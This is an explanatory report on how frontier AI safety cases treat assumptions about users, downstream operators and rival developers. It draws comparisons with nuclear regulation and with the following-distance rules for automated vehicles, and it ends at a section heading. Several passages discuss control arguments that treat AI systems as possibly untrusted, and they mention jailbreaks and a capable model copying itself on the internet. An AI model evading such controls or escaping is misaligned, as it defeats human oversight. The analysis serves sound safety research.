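# How AI safety cases treat the actions of users, other developers and downstream operators

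## What does a safety case assume about people outside the developer's control?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). It later spread to aviation, offshore energy, health care and automated vehicles. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing the risks of their models.

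Some people type requests into an AI system, some build products on it, and some train rival models. They are third parties, people whose actions can affect whether the system causes harm but whom the developer does not directly control. Almost any argument that the system is safe will depend somewhere on an assumption of restraint, a premise that a third party will not do something harmful it could do, or will take precautions it could skip.

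### How the argument fits together

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it. Finally, it goes to the decision-maker, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision. The developer bears the burden of proof, because everyone presumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

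A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Expectations about outsiders are mostly in the scope. In the illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can send requests to the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff. The developer also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to get more out of it. This allowance is partly a forecast of what outsiders will manage to do with the model, and the developer has to write a new case once progress uses it up.

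Engineers often draw safety case arguments as diagrams in goal structuring notation. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, gives the rules. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle. The top goal is broken into smaller goals that together are meant to establish it, and a parallelogram (a "strategy") can explain how they do so. Circles at the bottom point to evidence, such as a test report. Other elements are attached at the side: context, which defines terms or refers to documents; justifications, which explain the author's choices; and assumptions.

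An assumption appears as an oval marked with the letter A, and the working group defines it as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Authors use it to record what they take to be true of the system, its operating context, its users or its environment. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath that goal without being repeated. Dozens of test results can therefore depend on a single oval near the top that reads "users keep to the usage policy", even if the boxes containing those results never mention users.

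The standard's worked example, an industrial press, shows an alternative. One hazard is that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands. The diagram includes a goal that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and another that the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage, rather than an assumption that operators leave the cage in place. An inspection report supports the claim about the cage, while a note marks the claim about halting as needing more explanation. The diagram therefore addresses possible operator misconduct in a goal (a rectangle), which has to be proved, rather than in an assumption (an oval), which does not.

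It is not always obvious which shape a statement belongs in. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, argues that the definitions of "context" can be read in several ways, and that confidence in safety may be misplaced if readers do not share one reading. For example, "the model is available to vetted companies" could simply describe the access rules, or it could include an unargued claim that the vetting works. Adelard, which makes software for building these diagrams, says the assumption element can also mark a claim that another party must settle. A developer might use it this way to state an assumption of use for the companies that build on its model.

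Developers may also leave their assumptions unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer's framework for not specifying the assumptions that safety cases need, though the framework acknowledges that there are many.

### Where the system stops

Safety engineers divide the world into a system and its environment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress that all the hazards lie in the environment, so it makes sense to talk about safety only once someone has described the environment. They say this is why the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

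*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for applying the method to advanced AI, treats the contractors who review flagged outputs as part of the system, together with the models and ordinary software. It places users, online services and physical infrastructure in the deployment setting, with which the system interacts. The two groups differ in how much control the developer has over them. A developer can train its reviewers, write their procedures, test how well they catch bad outputs and show evaluators the results, but it can do none of this with users. It can gather evidence about how users tend to behave and limit what they are able to do, but it cannot specify their conduct as it specifies a component. The safety case therefore has to assume whatever else it needs from them.

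Bloomfield and Rushby name drawing the system boundary too narrowly as a cause of failure in complex systems. If the system is defined as just "the algorithm", the analysis leaves out the people who misread it, adapt to it or use it in ways its makers never intended. Guidance on human factors from other industries offers limited help, since it typically concerns trained operators and an AI service may be open to the general public. The maker of a general-purpose model also typically does not know where it will be used, so the companies that build applications have to describe the environment and find its hazards.

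Companies that use another developer's AI system cannot simply reuse that developer's safety case, because they do not control the same things. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, but had to withdraw the part that relied on Google DeepMind's internal oversight, which the robotics company does not have.

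Even within a well-drawn boundary, the analysis covers only the acts that somebody thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. If an act is missing from the list, the safety case neither models it nor records an assumption about it.

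### Six steps, and the third in particular

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case by a number. The developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, stays below an acceptable threshold during a fixed deployment window. Their example threshold is 0.1%. They model the procedure on frameworks such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what follows. It has six steps:

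1. Define the system and the deployment decision, for instance "give 1000 beta users access through a chat console".
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" becomes a list of concrete claims, such as that the model's weights (its trained parameters) will not leave the company's servers.
3. Justify deployment assumptions.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one model plus a classifier that monitors its outputs.
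5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems interacting, for instance when a malicious prompt spreads from one AI system to another.

Assumptions about outsiders belong in Step 3, which covers every claim in the argument that does not depend on how the AI systems behave. Two examples in Clymer and colleagues' summary are that the weights are secure from human actors and that "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, so a company with access to it can change how the model behaves.

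The paper lists these examples together, but they need quite different evidence. Whether outsiders can steal the weights depends on their abilities and the developer's defences, and Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by hiring independent auditors to try to breach the developer's security. They suggest no comparable test for the claim about fine-tuning, and it is hard to see what one would look like, because the terms of service work only if dozens of companies keep choosing to follow them, including under commercial pressure that nobody has yet observed. A signed contract shows only that a company promised to comply. Past compliance is better evidence, but it involved earlier models and earlier incentives to break the terms.

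If the claim is false, every result that depends on it describes a different system from the one in use. Steps 4 to 6 analyse the model as the developer configured it, but a customer might train it on harmful material. Clymer and colleagues note that deliberate modification can give a system dangerous capabilities it did not show before.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, object to the emphasis on the moment of release.

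They argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development to its retirement, and that it should explain the decisions that made the system safe as well as the tests it passed. This matters for third parties because a designer who considers early on that operators might remove a press's cage can build a press that stops when the cage is off, whereas one who considers it only at release can do little more than record the hope that operators will leave the cage on. Clymer and colleagues do want auditors to keep monitoring after release whether the case still holds, since users may find new ways around the safeguards. They also want evaluators to read an opposing "risk case" alongside it.

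### Who the outsiders are, and what an analyst can do about them

Users may try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules, or they may be careless. The developer has some control over them because it can monitor and close accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose locking a user out after each failed jailbreak, for longer each time, as a smartphone does after wrong PINs.

A downstream operator runs, adapts or builds a product on a model made by someone else. The operator can retrain the model, connect it to tools and give its own customers access to it. The developer can control what the operator does mainly through their contract and whatever monitoring it allows, and the operator's customers may have no agreement with the developer at all.

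A developer has no account to close or contract to enforce with other developers, and their actions affect its safety case in less obvious ways. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer who argues that lockouts keep users from finding jailbreaks should also show that jailbreaks found on open-source models are unlikely to work on its own model. Otherwise, attackers could practise on a rival's open-source model, where nobody locks them out, and the argument about lockouts would depend on what the rival had released.

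An analyst can treat a harmful act by any of these people in more than one way. For the company with fine-tuning access, the analyst can record "will follow the terms of service" as an assumption and test the model as released. This takes little work, but every later result then depends on the company following the terms. Alternatively, the analyst can assign a probability to a breach and work out what would happen if it occurred.

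The remaining option is to assume that the company will take the most harmful action within a stated range of ability and resources. Inability arguments, as Clymer and colleagues call them, work this way. A red team, testers who play the attacker, lists the strategies that people could pursue if the model had no restrictions. It designs safe stand-in tasks for those strategies, has the model fine-tuned to perform them, and shows that the model still fails. The argument then doesn't depend on the terms of service, because the test already covers a customer who breaks them.

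### What a failed assumption costs

The arithmetic of an assumption is short. Let A stand for "the assumption holds", here that every company with fine-tuning access follows the terms. Then

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm given A) + P(not A) × P(harm given not A)

The following numbers are invented. Say there is a 98% chance that A holds, a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe during the deployment window if it does, and a 0.05 chance if it does not:

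P(harm) = 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000098 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

That is above the example threshold of 0.1%, or 0.001. An analyst who took A for granted would have reported 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold. About nine-tenths of the risk comes from the case in which the assumption fails, which an oval leaves out.

More testing of the model as released would barely help a developer in this position meet the threshold. Halving the risk under normal use lowers the total only from 0.00110 to 0.00105, so the system still fails. If the developer instead halves the damage that a breach can do, say by monitoring what fine-tuned models produce, the total falls to about 0.0006 and the system passes.

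A is a claim about all commercial customers at once, so a 98% chance that it holds is consistent with each customer being very likely to comply. If twenty companies have access and each is 99.9% likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.999 to the twentieth power, or about 98%. With two hundred companies it is about 82%, and the total risk rises to roughly 0.9% even if a breach is no more dangerous than before. Clymer and colleagues discuss the same formula for many AI subsystems and reject it as naive, partly because developers respond to failed attempts. A developer might likewise tighten access for its other customers, but only after it catches the first one cheating.

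The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Buhl and colleagues use a far stricter one in their sketch: less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. If a breach had a 0.05 chance of causing such an event, the probability of a breach would have to stay below two in a million per year, even if the system posed no other risk. Nobody can be that sure of how an ordinary company will behave. At thresholds this strict, the developer cannot rely on an assumption of restraint alone and has to make a breach less harmful.

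This calculation assumes that someone can estimate P(A), which is doubtful. Unlike the wear of a bearing, a customer's decision to break its contract may depend on what the model turns out to be able to do and on how likely the customer thinks it is to get caught, and both can change after release. The calculation is still useful with rough numbers, because the analyst has to describe what would happen if the assumption were false. It also gives an estimate of what Feakins and colleagues call residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. In established safety practice, a named risk owner must either accept that risk or spend more to reduce it.

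### The cost of assuming nothing

Hardly any useful system would pass if safety cases assumed nothing about outsiders and planned for the worst from all of them. No industrial press, for example, is safe against an operator who cuts through the cage with a grinder and disables the switch behind it, so a regulator that required this level of safety could not approve any press.

Inability arguments assume that people could use the model with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues rate the evidence from these arguments as potentially strong but their scalability as weak, because the capabilities that make a model worth deploying also undermine the argument. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks in a large economy would probably also be able to do some of the dangerous things on the red team's list, such as supporting and copying itself on the internet.

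Their control arguments are less strict. The analyst divides users and AI systems into those who can be trusted and those who will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe, then tests whether the developer's safeguards stop the second group. This kind of argument can justify more capable systems, but it needs new assumptions. The weights must be secure, because an attacker who obtained them could run the model without the safeguards. Somebody must justify how the groups were divided. The red team must also be roughly as good at finding attacks as the real attackers, which, as Clymer and colleagues point out, means first working out who those attackers are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause harm.

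## How do nuclear regulators deal with the acts of outsiders?

The safety of a nuclear plant depends partly on people its operator does not control. Pilots fly over it, other companies run pipelines past it, saboteurs may attack it, and centuries from now somebody may drill into its buried waste. Regulators treat accidents, attacks and intrusions differently. They estimate how often accidents happen and set aside the rarest. They specify an attacker whom the operator must be able to defeat. At waste sites, they limit how long anyone may count on guards and fences, and they prescribe what to assume an intruder will do after that.

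Most of the rules discussed here are American, and some may soon change. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, published a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A presidential order requires the NRC to revise its rules, and by September the agency had proposed nearly all of the revisions, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

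### Screening accidents by distance and probability

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding safety guides that most of its member states use in national rules. Its *Hazards Associated with Human Induced External Events* (2023) covers accidents that people cause outside the plant and that the operator can do little or nothing to prevent. Examples include accidents caused by a speeding driver or by poor maintenance at a nearby factory. Sabotage is outside the guide's scope, although analysts may use the same methods to work out its effects.

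A region contains far more possible accidents than anyone can study in detail, so the analyst starts by discarding those too far away to matter. The IAEA lists typical distances that some states use for large plants of standard design:

| Source of the accident | Distance beyond which analysts usually ignore it |
|---|---|
| Sites that store or handle flammable, corrosive or explosive material | 5–10 km |
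| Sources of hazardous gas or vapour clouds | 8–10 km |
| Sources of fire, such as forests and fuel tanks | 1–2 km |
| Military munitions stores | 8 km |
| Take-off and landing at an airport | 8 km |
| Main air corridors and military flight zones | 4 km |
| Bombing and firing ranges | 30 km |

The analyst then replaces these generic figures with ones calculated for each source. An accident at a chemical works might produce both a pressure wave and a toxic cloud, and the cloud usually travels further, so the analyst uses the cloud's distance. Local conditions may also affect the distance, such as hills that shelter the plant or a prevailing wind that blows towards it. Pipelines count as mobile sources, like lorries and ships, because a leak can start anywhere along the route.

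If a source is close enough to affect the plant, the analyst estimates the yearly probability of the accident and leaves the accident out of the analysis if that probability is below a set level. Some states set the level at 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or one in ten million.

Distance cannot rule out ordinary air traffic, since an aircraft may come down anywhere. For this case the IAEA gives a simple calculation. The analyst counts crashes over a wide circle around the plant, typically 100 to 200 km in radius, and assumes that they fall evenly across it:

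yearly probability of a crash on the site = crashes per year in the region × (site area ÷ region area)

Take a circle of 150 km radius, which covers about 70,700 square kilometres, and a site of half a square kilometre. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that an airliner crashes somewhere in the circle once a century on average. Then

0.01 × (0.5 ÷ 70,700) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ per year

If airliners and military jets each crash once a century, and each has a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁸ of hitting the plant, an analyst who screens them separately can exclude both because each is below the limit of 10⁻⁷. Their combined probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. The IAEA allows screening by type of aircraft, but it also asks analysts to screen on the total for each category of event, and it calls 10⁻⁷ conservative if the limit applies to all crashes together. Without a check on the total, an analyst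 could exclude almost any hazard by dividing it into small enough parts.

The result also depends on the quality of the crash record. If no airliner has crashed in the region for 50 years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06 a year at the usual 95% confidence level (three divided by the number of years). That would put the probability at 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit. The analyst therefore needs data from a larger area, and the IAEA recommends adding data on similar sources worldwide. Where the data remain poor, it accepts engineering judgement that can be shown to be cautious.

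This method accounts for how careful pilots and factory managers are by using the frequency of accidents, which includes those caused by carelessness, so it does not need to assume that they act with restraint. The IAEA is much more sceptical of measures that depend on outsiders following instructions. It describes no-fly zones and limits on hazardous transport near the plant as generally the least reliable protection, to be used in addition to strong buildings, distance and barriers. A developer's terms of service are similar to a no-fly zone because they also depend on outsiders following instructions.

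Screening one hazard at a time can miss accidents that happen together. The IAEA guide covers knock-on effects, such as the fuel fire after a plane crash, but leaves combinations of separate hazards to a companion guide, *Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes*. This division is reasonable if the hazards are independent, because two rare, unrelated accidents will almost never coincide, but it works less well if they share a cause. One earthquake could break a gas pipeline and block the road that fire engines need, and an analyst who had already screened out the pipeline might not reconsider it. The IAEA partly addresses this by asking analysts to check whether a new hazard nearby could set off an old one, including any they had screened out, and by requiring operators to repeat the evaluation in their periodic safety reviews.

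### The attacker an operator must be able to defeat

Crash statistics don't help much with deliberate attacks, because attackers choose when and where to strike. The NRC therefore gives plant operators a description of an attacker, called the design basis threat, and requires them to build their defences against it. The description is in section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules.

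The attackers in the description have military training, know which equipment to hit, and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They come by land or water and may attack through one or more entrances. An insider may help them by passing on information, or may disable the alarms and join the fighting. Operators must also prepare for an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and on water, and a cyber attack.

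This is a worst-case assumption with an upper limit on the attacker's ability. The operator does not estimate how likely such an attack is, and may not argue that nobody would attempt it. It has to defend against the described attacker with "high assurance", as NRC puts it, but not against a more capable one. The limit varies with the facility, and some operators that store spent fuel do not have to plan for the waterborne bomb. The public text does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

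Under a US rule from 1967, an applicant for a reactor licence need not add design features or other measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule is section 50.13 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has repeated the exemption in section 53.110 of its newer licensing rules, *Attacks and destructive acts*.

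Together the two rules divide responsibility for attackers between the operator and the state, but the categories can overlap. A well-armed terrorist group could fit the description of the design basis attacker and also be an enemy of the United States. The exemption also does not specify an agency that must deal with the attacks that operators need not plan for. It relies on armed forces, intelligence services and airport security, which the government maintains for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that how much the NRC should demand of operators has been a significant issue in Congress, especially since the attacks of September 2001.

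Those attacks used airliners, but the design basis threat still includes only land and water vehicles, not aircraft. NRC regarded stopping a hijacked airliner from reaching a plant as the federal government's job. However, NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) required designers of new reactors to limit the damage if an airliner hit. This requirement is now section 50.150.

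The current rule, *Aircraft impact assessment* in the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long flights in the United States, carrying a typical fuel load. The speed and angle of impact must reflect how well both experienced and inexperienced pilots could control such an aircraft close to the ground. The designer must show that, with less reliance on action by the plant's staff, the reactor core stays cooled or the containment building stays intact, and the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. The NRC asks for realistic calculations in this assessment and treats the crash as more severe than the events a plant's basic design must withstand.

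The designer starts from the damage an aircraft crash would cause, so the same analysis covers crashes caused by terrorists, suicidal pilots or accidents. Nobody has to estimate how likely a hijacking is or know who might attempt one.

In December 2025, NRC tried to give the requirement an expiry date, along with many other rules, under a presidential order on deregulation. It withdrew the change to the aircraft rule in January 2026 after comments it judged "significant and adverse" (NRC, 2026), then issued a new final rule in April. The requirement now lapses on 8 April 2027 unless NRC extends it by up to five years after hearing from the public on costs and benefits.

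Opponents of the rule point out that NRC said in 2009 that compliance was not necessary for adequate protection of the public. Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule* (2026), an opinion article that wrongly reports the rule as already gone in January, blames it for delays at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The article relies on Rod Adams, a venture capital partner, who counted three rounds of redesign and more than two years of work. Jeremy Groom, acting head of NRC's reactor regulation office, also thinks the cost now outweighs the benefit. He mentions better security at airports and on aircraft, according to avi-go's *NRC Sets April 2027 Sunset Date for Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule*, a summary of his interview with the trade magazine Nuclear News. Some who objected to abolishing the rule argued that doing so would compromise adequate protection.

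Acting on Groom's point about airports would replace a property of the building with an assumption about other people's precautions. That may be sensible if airport security is good enough and the building is very expensive. But the safety of a reactor designed without the requirement would depend on airlines and screeners continuing to do their work throughout the plant's several decades of life.

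Another weakness of any fixed description of an attacker is that attackers can adapt to it. If they know that operators prepare for boats and lorries, they can look for something else. NRC responds by reviewing the design basis threat regularly and revising it when the threat changes. The description dates from 1979, and NRC amended it in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). It is also broad enough to cover many plans, since the attackers may split up, use deception and recruit insiders. Revision can still be slow. Almost eight years passed between the 2001 attacks and the aircraft rule, which applied only to new applications.

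### Guards who count for a hundred years

Buried nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any company or government can expect to last. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets US standards for the disposal of spent fuel and other long-lived waste, and its main limit on releases covers 10,000 years. Fences and guards can keep people from digging, but nobody can promise to maintain them for that long.

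EPA's solution is in 40 CFR 191.14, *Assurance requirements*. It concerns active institutional controls, meaning work that people must keep doing: controlling access to the site, maintaining it, monitoring it and cleaning up leaks. Operators should continue this work for as long as is practicable, but their safety calculations may not count any benefit from it more than 100 years after disposal. NRC set the same limit for shallower sites that take low-level waste (10 CFR 61.59), with the 100 years running from the day the site passes to its government owner.

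EPA thus requires precautions without always letting agencies rely on them. In its guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, EPA notes that the federal government has committed to keep ownership of the disposal sites, but it still tells the responsible agencies to assume that active controls will not reduce releases after the first 100 years. That is 1% of the period the standard covers, so a repository that needs guards to be safe cannot pass.

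EPA gives slightly more credit to passive controls, such as warning markers, which work without maintenance. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from the nuclear weapons programme, the Department of Energy may ask EPA to accept that these controls make intrusion less likely. It must first show that the markers will survive and that future intruders will understand them. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Passive institutional controls*, the credit can last no more than several hundred years, may shrink over time, and can never reduce the chance of intrusion to zero.

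The 100-year cut-off is a judgement, because no experiment could establish exactly when institutions stop working. EPA included it in six "qualitative assurance requirements", which it said in the Federal Register in 1985 were meant to give adequate confidence that a site would meet the numerical limits. A uniform cut-off also saves the regulator from judging, site by site, whose promises about the distant future are the most believable.

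### The prescribed borehole

Once the guards no longer count, someone has to decide what an intruder does. For Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, NRC decided this itself in a rule of 2001, section 63.322 of title 10. The Department of Energy, as applicant, has to calculate the consequences of a stylised scenario with these features:

- People exploring for groundwater drill into the repository once.
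- Their borehole goes straight through a decayed waste container and into the aquifer below.
- They use the drilling methods that are common in the region today.
- They do not seal the hole carefully, and it decays naturally.
- No solid waste falls down the hole, and the only radioactive material that counts is what water carries to the aquifer.
- No unlikely natural event adds to the release.

The department also has to work out when a container would first be weak enough for drillers to go through it without noticing, and then calculate the radiation dose that people nearby would receive.

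The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not ask how likely people were to drill into the Yucca Mountain repository, because nobody could know. A National Academy of Sciences committee that advised on the repository's standards in 1995 found no scientific basis for predicting human intrusion over thousands of years, since it would depend on what future people want from the ground, what tools they have and what they remember. No evidence could settle a dispute between an applicant who assumed that drillers would carry radiation detectors and stop in time and an opponent who assumed that they would dig up the waste for its metal. The committee proposed assuming that one borehole is drilled and assessing how well the repository would perform afterward.

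EPA took a different approach to the New Mexico repository, which is in a region with many oil and gas wells. The Department of Energy counts the deep boreholes that companies drilled in the surrounding basin over the past hundred years. It then assumes that drilling continues at that rate for the full 10,000 years, at random times and places and with present-day methods. In the first application, in 1996, this came to 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre over the 10,000 years.

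For a repository of half a square kilometre (a round number, not the real size), that would mean

46.8 × 0.5 ≈ 23 boreholes in 10,000 years

If guards prevented all drilling for the first century, the expected number of boreholes would fall by 0.23, so the design has to withstand roughly as many intrusions as it would without guards.

Both scenarios can be criticised as arbitrary. Critics could ask why the Yucca Mountain scenario assumes one borehole and not three, and why it leaves out the contaminated rock that a drill would bring to the surface. In New Mexico the number of boreholes comes from a count, but the count keeps changing. EPA's earlier general guidance said that analysts need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in sedimentary rock. The first application already exceeded that, and the rate rose further in later applications as drilling in the basin increased.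 A hundred years of records did not predict the drilling rate for even the next few decades, and the scenario has to cover ten thousand years.

The Academy committee answered that the borehole is meant to test the repository, not to forecast what will happen. The material that reaches the surface would be much the same wherever the waste lay, so it reveals little about whether the chosen site is a good one. This answer is convincing up to a point, because a test that applies to every applicant, and that no applicant wrote, is better than a prediction tailored to the applicant's needs. But the calculated dose covers only that one borehole, so treating it as the total danger from all future human activity would be a misuse.

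### What an AI developer would need in order to copy these methods

Screening requires records of past events. Aviation authorities have investigated crashes for decades, and next year's aircraft will be much like this year's. But developers of frontier AI replace their models within months, and they may never find out about misuse that succeeded. A year without a known catastrophe is compatible with a rate of up to three a year, by the same arithmetic as for the airliners, so it doesn't help show that the rate is one in ten million.

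The screening formula also treats each crash as a separate accident. Misuse of AI is often deliberate and copied, since thousands of people can try a working jailbreak the same day somebody posts it. An internet service also has no equivalent of the 8 km between a plant and an airport. Screening could still suit accidents by careless users, which are frequent enough to count, but the IAEA does not use it to judge how likely sabotage is, and AI developers have no better reason to use it for deliberate misuse.

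For a design basis threat, someone other than the operator has to describe the attacker. The NRC does this for reactors, and it is part of a government with its own intelligence services. In the framework by Clymer and colleagues, the developer's own red team describes the attacker. The developer therefore defines the threats it will be judged against, and it will be under pressure to imagine attackers it can already stop.

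The developer also needs a state that will deal with attackers stronger than those its safety case covers. A reactor operator can leave a foreign air force out of its plans because the country has an air force of its own. If an AI developer leaves foreign intelligence services out of its safety case, it should be able to name the agency protecting its model from them and describe what that agency does. Otherwise, the safety case omits a risk that nobody is defending against.

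Time limits on credit are the easiest of the four to adopt, since they require little more than a date. For example, a developer could assume for six months that its customers will keep to the terms of service, and then have to produce fresh evidence or remove the assumption. The one-year allowance in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues already works similarly. But when the credit for guards expires at a waste site, hundreds of metres of rock still cover the waste. A developer needs an equivalent safeguard, such as a model that cannot do the dangerous task at all. Without one, its safety argument will fail when the credit expires.

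A stylised scenario works only if a regulator has the authority to prescribe it and methods of intrusion change slowly. A regulator could require every developer to show what happens if, say, one customer with fine-tuning access trains the model to assist with cyber attacks. Nobody would then have to argue about how likely such a customer is. But developers would know the scenario in advance, and could train a model to resist that kind of tampering while real attackers switched to another. The regulator could change the scenario often or keep its details secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to compare developers' results.

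## How do the safety rules for automated vehicles treat other road users?

An automated vehicle drives within a few metres of people whom its maker does not control. They brake without warning, change lanes without looking and step off the kerb. A nuclear analyst can leave a chemical works out of the analysis if it is far enough away, but these people are too close to leave out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway, surrounded by other cars, that can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it. Cars get into this position on any motorway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it could not use those motorways.

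Human drivers rely on assumptions about what other road users will do. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, drivers owe others a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable care but not to prepare for the worst that anyone could do. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned this idea into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS sets numerical limits on how the people around a car are assumed to behave. An engineer can then prove that the car will not cause a crash as long as those people stay within the limits.

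"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because test driving takes too long. It puts the human record at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and suggests society would expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Simulation is difficult because other drivers react to what the vehicle does. A new version of the software might make a rare, odd manoeuvre that confuses them, and a simulator that engineers had checked against the old version might not reproduce their confusion.

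### The minimum following distance

The simplest case in RSS has two cars in one lane. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind needs a moment to notice before it brakes too. The calculation uses six quantities:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
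- b_min is the least deceleration with which the rear car then brakes.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes of the front car.

During the response time the rear car travels at most v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a ρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v stops after v² ÷ 2b. The rear car therefore travels another (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b_min before it stops, while the front car travels v_f² ÷ 2b_max. The gap has to make up the difference:

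d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response and braking of 4 m/s² by the rear car. The rear car needs

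20 + 1 + 22² ÷ 8 = 81.5 m

to stop. If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², it stops after 400 ÷ 16 = 25 m, so the gap must be 56.5 m. If the rear car may assume that the front car never exceeds 6 m/s², the front car travels 33.3 m and the gap falls to 48.2 m.

The assumption about the driver in front therefore changes the length of road each car needs by about 8 m. The table shows the effect on traffic if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

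| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | about 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | about 1,170 |
| No limit (it may stop dead) | 81.5 m | about 830 |

The last row is the pure worst-case assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic can't flow normally if every car ahead is treated as if it were already standing still.

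If the rear car keeps a gap of 48.2 m and the front car brakes harder than assumed, at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). That worst case also assumes the rear car speeds up during its response time. If it holds its speed instead, it stops after 70 m, within the 73 m available. Cautious assumptions about the rear car, which its maker controls, can therefore compensate for a mistaken assumption about the driver in front. A safety analyst might look for a similar margin in an AI system, where a strong safeguard could make up for a customer who behaves worse than expected.

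A rear car that starts at a safe distance and follows the rule will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than b_max or drive backwards. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder within ρ seconds, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens in the meantime, so the car returns to a safe state and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

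Other researchers have checked the mathematics. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe found in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof for movement along the lane, checked with a theorem prover (a program that verifies proofs). These checks don't show whether real drivers stay within b_max.

RSS has to assume more about the other driver when two cars are driving towards each other. The distance that counts as safe leaves room for both cars to brake to a stop, with the car on the wrong side of the road braking harder. If the wrong-way driver carries on at full speed, that distance may be too short. The automated car therefore relies on a driver who has already made a serious mistake to brake, whereas when following another car it relies on the driver ahead only to brake no harder than a set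 limit.

### Who sets the limits, and how often drivers exceed them

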